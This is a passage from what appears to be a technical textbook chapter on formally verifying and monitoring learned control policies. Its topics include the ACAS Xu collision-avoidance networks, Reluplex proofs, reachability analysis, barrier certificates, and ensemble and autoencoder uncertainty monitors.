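The developers of the AI Clinician could not calculate what an untried dose would do to a patient. An aircraft's motion is easier to predict because it follows simple equations. Engineers can calculate where two aircraft will be a second after any turn, so they can attempt a mathematical proof that covers every state in a given range, whereas a test covers only some of them. Much of the research on such proofs uses a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a policy that tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

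### A policy computed backwards

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed with the US Federal Aviation Administration. TCAS, the existing system on large passenger and cargo aircraft, follows hand-written rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that these rules assume pilots respond in a fixed way, which they don't always do. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, and the aircraft hit another whose pilot was obeying TCAS.

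ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities allow for many kinds of pilot response. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one. A computer finds the best action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. One step before that moment, it adds each action's penalty to the average penalty of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It records the action with the lowest total, moves one step further back and repeats. The computer needs no trial and error, because it visits every state on a grid and already has the transition probabilities.

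The result depends on the accuracy of those probabilities. Kochenderfer and colleagues show a simplified version that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so it gives no advisory when less than five seconds remain before a potential collision, although a real pilot might react in time. ACAS X also issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches.

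The ACAS Xu table has seven variables: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five possible advisories, four are turns, left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The fifth, "clear of conflict", requires no turn.

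The table held five action values for each of 120 million grid points and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce it. They later divided the work among 45 smaller networks for speed, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation.

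The single network's advisory differed from the table's in only 2 per cent of states, but most states may need no turn. Where the table called for a turn, the training method reproduced the advisory 90 to 94 per cent of the time, so errors were more common in the states where the system has to act. This made little difference overall in simulated encounters. The final set of 45 networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. Over 10 million equally weighted encounters, that would be 1,451 near collisions against 1,472, a difference that chance could easily produce.

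These networks learned from a table, not from experience, but they are still a fair test of how to verify a learned policy, because a proof applies to the finished network regardless of how its parameters were set. Like many policies trained by reinforcement learning, they take in a state and output a value for each action, and the action with the best value is chosen. They are unusually easy to verify because they have few inputs, training covered the whole grid, the table provides the intended answer for comparison, and the equations of motion are known. A method that cannot verify these networks is therefore unlikely to work for the forest drone, while success here would be weaker evidence about harder policies.

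### Choosing an action when the state is uncertain

The table assumes an exact state, but the aircraft has only noisy measurements. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability b. For each action it multiplies the value in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results. Julian and colleagues write the chosen action as

a* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ b(sᵢ) Q(sᵢ, a)

Suppose that in a simplified vertical encounter, an intruder will probably pass well below, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is on a collision course. A collision has a value of −100 and a climb advisory has a value of −1. If the intruder is on a collision course, holding altitude always ends in a collision, and climbing leaves a 4 per cent chance of one.

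| Action | Value if the intruder will pass below (80%) | Value if it is on a collision course (20%) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −100 | −20 |
| Climb | −1 | −5 | −1.8 |

A policy based only on the most likely state would choose to hold, because holding has a value of 0 in that state and climbing has a value of −1. But when the values are weighted by the probability of each state, climbing has a much higher value than holding. Climbing remains the better choice as long as the chance of a collision course is above about 1 per cent.

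The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the tracking software put the chance of a collision course at 0.5 per cent when it was really 20 per cent, the aircraft would hold. The values in the table are also calculated as if the aircraft's exact state will be known from the next second onwards, which can make waiting look better than it is.

Weighting also makes it harder to replace the table with a network. If a network gave "hold" a value of −5.5 instead of −100 on a collision course, and got the other three values right, it would still rank the actions correctly in both states. But the weighted value of holding would be −1.1, which is higher than −1.8, so the aircraft would hold. This is why Julian and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce the values as well as the best action.

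### What Reluplex proves

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving statements about a network's inputs and outputs, and applied it to an early prototype of the 45 networks. An analyst specifies a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. Reluplex then searches that range for a counterexample, an input whose outputs violate the property. If it completes the search without finding one, the property holds for every input in the range, including those that nobody has tested.

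This is possible because the networks' hidden nodes are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which nodes are positive and which are zero, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method can solve.

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. Checking three cases proves that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. If x is positive, the second node is zero, so the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node is zero, so the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If x is zero, the output is zero.

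Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a node's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairing the inconsistency, and dividing the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same node keep failing. As in the tiny network, settling one node often settles others, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. The worst case is still exponential, because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

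They checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
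| With a slower intruder close ahead and flying away, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Four rules, each naming the correct advisory in one region | 1 each | Proved |

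Proving the first property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing in total. The attempt to prove the strong-turn property, which covered every distance, angle and speed its network accepts, ran out of time.

The violation after "weak left" confirmed a disagreement with the table that simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. It judged the other violation acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. That may be reasonable, but a safety case would need to explain why the original requirement was wrong, since otherwise a team could excuse any violation after seeing it.

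Reluplex can also address sensor error. Katz and colleagues used it to check, at five input points, whether changing every input by up to δ could alter the advisory. At three of the points, no change of up to 0.1 could. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could alter the advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. To use such a result, engineers would have to compare δ with the errors of the real sensors and show that the unchanged advisory was the right one. Five points are also very few for a policy that has to work across its whole input range.

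Reluplex's proofs could also be wrong because, for speed, it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and kept them small, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

### Why a correct advisory can come too late

Proving a property of the network can show very little about whether aircraft will collide. One proved property covers an approaching intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or faster. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The property rules out an absurd output, but an advisory would have had to come much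 earlier to prevent the collision.

The full system's advisory can also differ from the network's output for a single state, because ACAS Xu averages over several possible states, while Reluplex examines one exact state at a time. Suppose two states are equally likely, with the intruder slightly to the left in one and slightly to the right in the other. Let turning away from the intruder score 0, turning towards it 10, and "clear of conflict" 1, where lower is better. The best action in each state is a turn, but either turn averages 5 and "clear of conflict" averages 1, so the system advises no turn. Proving that "clear of conflict" is never best in any single state therefore doesn't prove that the system will never advise it. If a proof shows that one particular advisory is best in every state, the result also holds for the full system, because that advisory must have the lowest average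 score.

Finally, the system issues a new advisory every second. Each advisory changes the aircraft's heading, and so the next state, and determines which of the 45 networks runs next. To show that the aircraft stays safe, an analyst has to follow this loop through the whole encounter.

### Following every path

Closed-loop reachability does this for whole sets of states. The forward version starts with a set of possible states, finds every advisory the policy could give in them, and uses the equations of motion to calculate all the states that could follow a second later. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, no encounter that begins in the starting set can end in one. To keep the calculation manageable, most forward methods enlarge the sets slightly at each step, so an apparent collision may result only from the enlargement.

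Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision and looked for encounters that could lead to one. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

The method first rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it. The first attempt used grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All the states in a grid cell then get the same advisory, so running the network once covers infinitely many states. This works for any kind of network because it doesn't require analysing the network's internal calculations.

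The program divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 pieces and searched backward from each one. It calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if they had followed a given advisory. It then ran the network on each grid cell there and discarded the cells where the network would have advised something else. It repeated these steps to go further back in time. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, a complete encounter leads from normal flight to a near collision. If every branch ends before that, no such encounter exists.

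A proof of this kind applies to the system with rounding. It would apply to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's software rounded the state in the same way, which Bak and Tran suggest as a route to certification. Rounding might also cause a near collision that the original networks would avoid, so Bak and Tran replayed each suspicious encounter with those networks. If the near collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

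The analysis made assumptions that favored the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft flew at a constant speed and followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew in a straight line at a constant speed. The program checked for near collisions only once a second. An encounter that goes wrong even with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder is strong evidence against the networks, but a proof of safety under the same assumptions does not cover noisy sensors or an intruder that turns.

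### The unsafe encounters

The program found near collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. In one, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In a more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The network's turn command brought the aircraft back in front of the intruder, causing a near collision that would not have happened without the system.

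The risk ratio, the usual measure of these systems, can hide such cases. It is the probability of a near collision when the system is used, divided by the probability when it is not. Suppose 100 simulated encounters would end in near collisions without the system. If the system prevents 96 of these and causes one in another encounter, five occur and the risk ratio is 0.05. A system that prevented 95 and caused none would have the same ratio. A safety case should report the new collisions separately, because the policy itself introduces these hazards.

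A third encounter lasted 159 seconds, and the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where its numerical bearing jumps from −π to π. A tiny change in the physical situation therefore produced the largest possible change in this input to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the problem lies in how the designers encoded the state, and more accurate sensors would not help.

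Since many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the aircraft's speed. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and with a finer grid, they proved that the rounded system had no near collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a failure in the original networks, at 964 feet per second. The proved range is around the speed of sound, about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour. The original networks were meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards, so the proof leaves out most of the operating envelope, including the speeds of most uncrewed aircraft.

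Random testing would have found some of these problems but not others. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, with starting conditions spread evenly over the whole range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch were unsafe, or about one in 88,000. With the aircraft converging vertically as well, the rate was about one in 21 million. In those simulations, no unsafe encounter involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964. Neither the rates nor the backward search can be used to estimate how often the system would fail in service, because real encounters do not occur evenly across all speeds and angles, and the search shows only that an unsafe encounter is possible.

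All of these results concern an early research prototype of the neural networks, so they do not show that the original table or any later version of ACAS Xu has the same faults. They do show more generally that proving sensible properties of a network does not establish that it is safe. Katz and colleagues had proved several such properties of the prototype, and it still led to near collisions under ideal conditions.

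The backward search was practical because an encounter between two aircraft can be described with few numbers. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system, with half as many neurons per layer and one fixed speed for each aircraft, took 227 processor-hours. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran needed about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. But each added variable multiplies the number of grid cells. Describing the delivery vehicle's surroundings would require 20 coordinates, for the positions of the goal, the obstacle and eight unsafe zones relative to the vehicle. With ten steps for each coordinate, there would be 10²⁰ cells, before counting the vehicle's own speed and heading.

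### Randomised policies and uncertain transitions

In Bak and Tran's model, every action has exactly one result. If a gust may push the aircraft or a pilot may respond late, each state can lead to many others. A method that ignores their probabilities will usually find some path to a collision, however unlikely. The same happens with a randomised policy that occasionally picks a bad action. In these cases, calculating an upper limit on the probability of a collision is more useful.

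One way to do this is abstraction, which groups states into regions and finds the highest and lowest probability of moving from each region to another. Suppose the chance of a collision within the next second is 0.2 per cent at the most dangerous point of a region and zero at the safest. The program assumes 0.2 per cent throughout. For an aircraft that spends 50 seconds in the region, the upper limit on the collision probability is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, even if no real flight would stay at the most dangerous point. Smaller regions give a tighter limit but take more computing. The program can treat a randomised policy the same way. If the probability of a turn varies between 90 and 98 per cent within a region, the program uses whichever value makes a collision more likely.

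Edoardo Bacci and David Parker developed this approach for learned policies in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An abstraction with upper and lower limits uses the worst state in each region, so it needs no assumption about how often the system visits each state, but it does need correct transition probabilities or correct limits on them. The Markov chain for the delivery vehicle instead used a single estimate for each group of states, so its results could be too low without any sign of the error.

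A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns every state a number, which is zero or above in the states it certifies as safe and negative in the unsafe ones. If the system starts with B at zero or above, and no step can then take B below zero, it never reaches an unsafe state. For the corridor robot, a natural candidate for B is the distance to the nearest person minus the robot's stopping distance. An analyst who knows the equations of motion can try to prove that B stays at zero or above without listing every path.

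Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, construct approximate certificates for systems whose equations are unknown. They run the policy many times and record whether each complete run violated a safety constraint. A second neural network compresses the camera images from these runs into short lists of numbers. An optimisation program then draws one boundary around a cautious estimate of the safe region in these compressed states and another around a generous estimate. The safety of states between the two boundaries is in doubt, so the method generates more training situations from them.

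Each boundary comes with a figure for the probability of a violation, which holds at a chosen level of confidence. The figure rises with the number of violations in the sample and the number of parameters in the certificate, and falls as the number of runs grows. With 1,000 runs, 50 violations and 11 parameters, for example, the figure would be at least 6 per cent, plus a margin for confidence.

Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Ant, it controls a four-legged robot.

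| Task | Limits on violation probability after initial training | After further training on doubtful states |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% |
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% |

The further training narrowed the range considerably. The narrowest ranges among the other training methods compared were 10 to 19 per cent for CartPole and 9 to 24 per cent for Ant. The account does not give the number of runs or the confidence level, so it is unclear how much evidence supports these figures.

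The method also depends more heavily on the distribution of states than abstraction does. Its limits hold only for future runs that resemble the sampled ones, so they no longer apply if the wind changes or the robot carries a heavier load. The method assumes that every run starts in a safe state, which would need care for the delivery vehicle because it did worse when it started close to an obstacle. The certificate takes the compressed image as input, so it gives the same result for any two states that the compression fails to distinguish, such as a wet floor and a dry one that look alike.

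In return, the method can handle larger systems. It never analyses the policy network or the equations of motion, so it works from camera images alone on Ant, which has eight motorised joints. Prashant and Easwaran say that methods based on model checking and known dynamics still struggle to scale to complex environments. By comparison, Bak and Tran's search covered five continuous variables (two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed) and networks of 300 hidden nodes.

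The larger systems have much weaker guarantees. A violation probability of up to 18 per cent may be acceptable for a simulated robot, but the ACAS Xu networks had a near-collision probability of about 1.5 in 10,000 in simulation. Showing a rate that low from samples, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 20,000 independent runs without a violation, and random runs could still miss an encounter like the one at 964 feet per second.

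## Ensembles and image models that report their own uncertainty

Guarantees based on sample runs stop applying when conditions change, and nobody can foresee every change. A monitor instead checks the controller as it runs and raises an alarm when the situation differs so much from training that the next action may be unsafe. A fallback policy, such as stopping, then takes over.

Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, published two studies of such monitors in 2023. In one, Eilers and colleagues trained several agents for the same task and treated disagreement between them as a sign of too little training. In the other, *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues used a model of camera images to detect unfamiliar obstacles.

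### Disagreement between trained agents

An ensemble of agents estimates epistemic uncertainty by the spread of their action values for a state. Training brings these values together, so a wide spread suggests that the agents have had little experience of that state.

This works only if the agents differ to begin with. Bootstrapping gives each agent a different random sample of the training experience. Random prior functions add more variety. With them, the action value that agent k calculates is

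Qₖ(s, a) = f(s, a; θₖ) + β p(s, a; θ̂ₖ)

Here f is the network that training adjusts, p is a second network whose random parameters never change, and β scales p's output. Suppose the true value of braking in a familiar state is 0.9, and the prior term βp contributes 3 for one agent and −2 for another. Training moves their f terms to −2.1 and 2.9, so both agents estimate 0.9. In an unfamiliar state, training has not adjusted f to cancel the prior term, so the two estimates will probably be far apart. Without the priors, networks of the same design might extrapolate in the same way and agree by accident.

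The controller then takes the action with the highest average value if the variance of the agents' estimates is below a threshold, σ². Otherwise it switches to the fallback policy. Suppose five agents in the corridor robot estimate the value of braking for a person at 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, which gives a variance of 0.0002. For a forklift truck, which none of them encountered in training, their estimates are −1.2, −0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, with a variance of about 0.6. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot would act normally towards the person and stop for the forklift.

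Early results with simulated cars were encouraging. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) reports that an ensemble with random priors fell back to safe actions in situations outside its training, where a standard agent without an uncertainty estimate collided. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) reports that the same kind of ensemble could detect situations at intersections that were absent from its training.

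### Equally good actions

A monitor cannot always see the action values, because a supplier may deliver each agent as a sealed unit that outputs only an action. Actions such as "up" and "left" have no average. Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher (2022), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions*, therefore proposed counting how many agents choose each action and calculating the variance of those counts. With ten agents and four actions, the average count is 2.5. If all ten choose the same action, the action count variance is (7.5² + 3 × 2.5²)/4, or 18.75.

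| Agents choosing each of four actions | Action count variance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 | Lowest |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 | Intermediate |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 | Highest |

Unlike with the variance of action values, a low number here means high uncertainty, so the fallback takes over when the number drops below the threshold.

The middle row is ambiguous. On a grid where agents move only up, down, left and right, an agent that starts diagonally below its goal can go up first or right first and arrive at the same time. Well-trained agents will split between the two, and the monitor will record uncertainty although neither choice is dangerous. Eilers and colleagues mapped the action count variance over a grid and found this false uncertainty along the diagonals leading to the goal and at the end of a line of obstacles, where the agent could pass on either side.

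The variance of action values is less affected by this problem. If passing on the left and passing on the right are both worth 0.90, ten well-trained agents may split evenly over which side is better even though their value estimates differ by only about 0.01. A developer who has access to the action values should therefore use their variance rather than the disagreement among chosen actions.

Many robot policies, however, have no action values because they learn by imitating demonstrations. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), which studies a surgical robot, points out that demonstrations may go round an object on either side. If the ensemble's outputs then vary, it is unclear whether the agents lack training or have learned both routes. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) warns that an ensemble can mistake familiar states for unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

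Later work has tried to separate the two causes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) replaces variance with entropy, a measure of how scattered the outputs are. If half the sampled actions steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right, their variance is the same as if they were spread evenly from 52 degrees left to 52 degrees right. Entropy is lower for the two tight groups than for the even spread, so it can distinguish two clear options from general confusion.

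*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes several slightly altered copies of a single policy instead of training an ensemble. The policy uses random noise to generate its actions, and every copy receives the same noise. This should prevent the copies from choosing different actions by chance, so that the remaining disagreement comes from the altered parameters. The robot carries out only the original policy's action. The method requires less training than an ensemble, but it assumes that small changes to one policy reveal as much uncertainty as separate training would.

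### Subtracting the uncertainty of a familiar state

Agents in an ensemble can disagree simply because several actions are equally good. To correct for this, Eilers and colleagues compare the present state with the nearest familiar state. If the agents also disagree there, where they have had enough training, that part of the disagreement is probably harmless. The corrected uncertainty is the familiar state's action count variance minus the present state's, in that order because a lower variance means higher uncertainty.

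Suppose ten agents on a diagonal split 5–5 both in the familiar state and when a new obstacle appears far away. The difference is zero, and the monitor correctly raises no alarm. In another position, all ten agree in the familiar state but split 3–3–2–2 when a new obstacle appears. The difference is 18.75 − 0.25 = 18.5, a strong sign of trouble.

The correction also makes the monitor less sensitive in positions that were already ambiguous. If a new obstacle scatters the agents' choices 3–3–2–2 on the diagonal, the difference is only 6. This is the largest difference possible there, because ten agents choosing among four actions cannot split more evenly. A threshold of 7 would therefore never trigger an alarm on the diagonal, though it would still detect confusion in positions where there had been one clear choice.

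In the experiments, the researchers made the familiar counterpart by hand, replacing the new obstacle, whose location they knew, with a known obstacle or an empty square. The choice of replacement can affect whether the monitor detects the new obstacle. Suppose a new obstacle stands directly above an agent on the diagonal, and half the ensemble would drive into it. With a known obstacle in that square, all ten agents would go right, so the difference is 12.5 and the monitor can raise an alarm. With an empty square, the agents split 5–5 as before, so the difference is zero. Eilers and colleagues tried both replacements but do not state which one produced their reported results.

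A robot in operation would have to make this replacement itself, so it would first have to identify the unfamiliar object, which is what the monitor was supposed to do. Eilers and colleagues leave to future work a general way of finding the nearest familiar state. One option could be to search stored training states for the closest match, but the designer would have to decide what counts as close. A green forklift may look more like a green pallet than like a blue forklift, and comparing it with the pallet would give the wrong correction. Other changes, such as a wet floor or a heavier load, involve no object to replace.

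### Results on the grid

The grid measured 10 by 10 squares. Each agent trained for a million steps with ten randomly placed obstacles. For the test, the researchers placed a line of known obstacles in the middle, with the goal at its end, and added one obstacle of a kind the agents had never encountered. They then tried every possible position of the new obstacle and of the agent.

A miss was a position where the agent would hit the new obstacle and the monitor gave no warning. The researchers adjusted the monitors to have similar false alarm rates so that their misses could be compared fairly.

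| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4.16% | None |
| Ensemble alone | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble with correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The ensemble alone removed 91 per cent of the misses, and the correction removed a little over a third of those that remained. Eilers and colleagues state that the corrected monitor reduced misses by a factor of about 1.75 compared with the plain ensemble and about 20 compared with no monitor, but the unrounded rates give factors of about 1.6 and 17.

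These rates are averages over positions, many of them far from the obstacle, so they do not give the chance of a collision on a journey. They also assume that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. A real fallback can fail, for example if the alarm comes too late for the robot to stop. The researchers tuned several settings, including the alarm thresholds, and report no tests of the tuned monitors on separate layouts, so the corrected monitor's advantage might be smaller on a different grid.

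### Agreement on the wrong action

Unless several actions are equally good, disagreement suggests that at least some agents are wrong, but agreement does not show that they are right. If all ten agents would drive into the new obstacle, the action count variance is 18.75, the value for perfect certainty. Every agent in an ensemble usually has the same sensors, reward function and simulator, so an error in any of these can cause all of them to make the same mistake. Ten corridor robots trained without a moisture sensor would agree on a braking point that was too late for a wet floor. Ten sepsis policies trained on the same hospital records could agree on a dose that looked good only because healthier patients had received it.

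Recent experiments also suggest that disagreement between models becomes less informative when monitoring matters most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied five versions of a model that predicts the consequences of actions. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.68 in situations typical of a policy doing its task, but 0.03 in situations produced by random behaviour, which the paper treats as inconclusive. A monitor that works well in mildly unusual states may therefore be uninformative in very unusual ones.

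The alarm threshold can fail too. Developers often set it from familiar data, for instance just above the disagreement found in nearly all of those data. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), an ensemble's variance often stayed below such a threshold when the experimenters used it to judge a different type of policy, so the signal hardly changed. That ensemble supplied a training reward, not a safety alarm, but a monitor with the same fault would rarely trigger its fallback. Larger networks may worsen the problem, since *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that measured epistemic uncertainty can collapse as models grow, even though they have not necessarily learned what to do in unfamiliar situations.

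### How the safety argument could fail

Eilers and colleagues make their monitor part of a safety argument whose top claim is that the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is sufficiently low. They identify possible causes of failure, then present measures against them during development and operation. Uncertainty estimation is one of these measures, and they do not expect it to support the claim alone.

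They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong even if its evidence is accurate. Some concern the claim's context. The definition of the operating environment may be incomplete, or the robot's perception may be worse than the argument assumes. The gridworld tests cannot rule out either problem because they included only one type of layout and no random variation.

Other defeaters concern the evidence and the reasoning. Tests may miss rare situations that nobody has thought of, so good results may not carry over to them. The analysts may also have missed a cause of failure, such as agents agreeing on a wrong action. If the analysts list "too little training" as the cause and "the agents will disagree" as the remedy, they leave out errors that all the agents share.

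One way to express confidence in such an argument is to count how many of its identified defeaters the developers have eliminated, a method Eilers and colleagues take from earlier work on safety cases. Developers who have found ten defeaters and eliminated eight would report eight out of ten. This ratio shows what remains to be done, but it is not a probability. The two remaining defeaters may matter more than the other eight together, and a team that searches less thoroughly can report a better ratio.

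The researchers recommend improving the system and the argument in cycles. In their example, the safety claim requires fewer than 3 misses per 1,000. The corrected ensemble meets this limit, but the plain one does not. The researchers offer the limit only as an illustration and do not derive it from an acceptable risk. A real safety case would need a limit per journey or per hour instead of per grid position.

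### An image model beside a warehouse vehicle

Schmoeller Roza and colleagues used a single policy and checked its camera images instead of its actions. The policy drives a simulated vehicle through a warehouse to collect a pallet. A conventional path planner proposes a route without accounting for obstacles, and a conventional controller turns the route into speed and steering commands. The learned policy can change these commands to avoid a collision, so all obstacle avoidance depends on it.

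The policy receives an 84-by-84-pixel colour image and the coordinates of the vehicle and the goal. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision and loses 10 for running out of time. It also loses 0.1 at every step on which it departs noticeably from the proposed command, so it should intervene only when it predicts a risk of collision.

The monitor is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress images and then redraw them. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, z, and the decoder reconstructs the image from such a list. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

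ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the image accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q for the image departs from the standard distribution p(z). Together they give a lower bound, the ELBO, on the log probability the model assigns to the image. Images like those in training should have a high ELBO.

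The uncertainty score is the image's ELBO divided by the highest ELBO of any familiar image. When the ELBOs are negative, as logarithms of small probabilities are, an image that the model fits worse gets a higher score. For example, if the best familiar image has an ELBO of −2,000 and a new image has −5,000, the new image's score is 2.5.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on 20,000 images of a warehouse with blue and dark red obstacles, and checked it on another 2,000 images with green obstacles of different shapes. After ten passes through the training data, it reproduced the familiar obstacles clearly but blurred the green ones and got their shapes or colours wrong. The researchers then ran the policy among the green obstacles for 10,000 steps, or about 70 episodes, and calculated the uncertainty of the last image of each episode.

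Some episodes that ended in a crash had high uncertainty, and very few of the others did, but some crashes had low uncertainty. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues give three possible explanations: the policy may have been poorly trained even for familiar situations, the autoencoder may have failed to recognise a new obstacle, or the vehicle may have hit something familiar, such as a wall. Only the autoencoder's failure would be an error by the monitor. The researchers say they must separate these causes before they can judge how effective the monitor is. When they repeated the test with familiar obstacles, the uncertainty scores were much lower and more consistent.

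The experiment does not show that the monitor would have warned in time, because it scored only about 70 of 10,000 images, all taken when the episode was already over. A green obstacle may fill the view of a vehicle that has just crashed, but a useful warning has to come while the obstacle is still several metres away and small in the image. An obstacle five pixels by five takes up about 0.35 per cent of the image, so it may have little effect on a score calculated from the whole image.

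Scoring only final images may also make the monitor look more selective than it is. A successful episode ends with the vehicle beside a pallet, possibly with no green obstacle in view. Its last image would then have low uncertainty even if the vehicle had driven safely past several green obstacles, any of which might have set off a false alarm. The researchers saved the state, action and reward at each step, so they could have scored the earlier images and measured how long before each crash the uncertainty rose.

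A more basic limitation is that the score measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the policy's action is doubtful, because the autoencoder does not receive the action. A new poster on a wall could raise the uncertainty even if the policy would drive past it correctly, and the uncertainty could stay low at a familiar junction where the policy often turns too late. The score cannot reveal changes invisible to the camera, such as a heavier load. It may also miss some visible changes, because the autoencoder did not fully reproduce the texture of the floor. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues say this would need investigation if the floor could have oil, large cracks or holes.

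They also suggest using the uncertainty to set an upper limit on the estimated risk. If a state has a 30 per cent probability of being unfamiliar, the probability of a failure caused by unfamiliarity should be below 30 per cent. This reasoning is valid, but the ELBO ratio is not a probability, and converting it into one would require data on how often unfamiliar scenes occur in service. The researchers list what to do after an alarm as another high-priority question for later work.

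### Using uncertainty during training

Uncertainty estimates can also influence what a policy learns. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues developed the Uncertain Safety Critic in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025). Bethell and colleagues presented a shorter account at a conference in May 2026. A safety critic is a network that predicts the future cost of an action, where costs represent events such as touching a hazard. Training discourages actions with high predicted cost.

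An ordinary safety critic may underestimate the danger of actions it has rarely seen. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) introduced a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. This can make safe actions look dangerous too, so a robot trained with such a critic may avoid hazards by barely moving.

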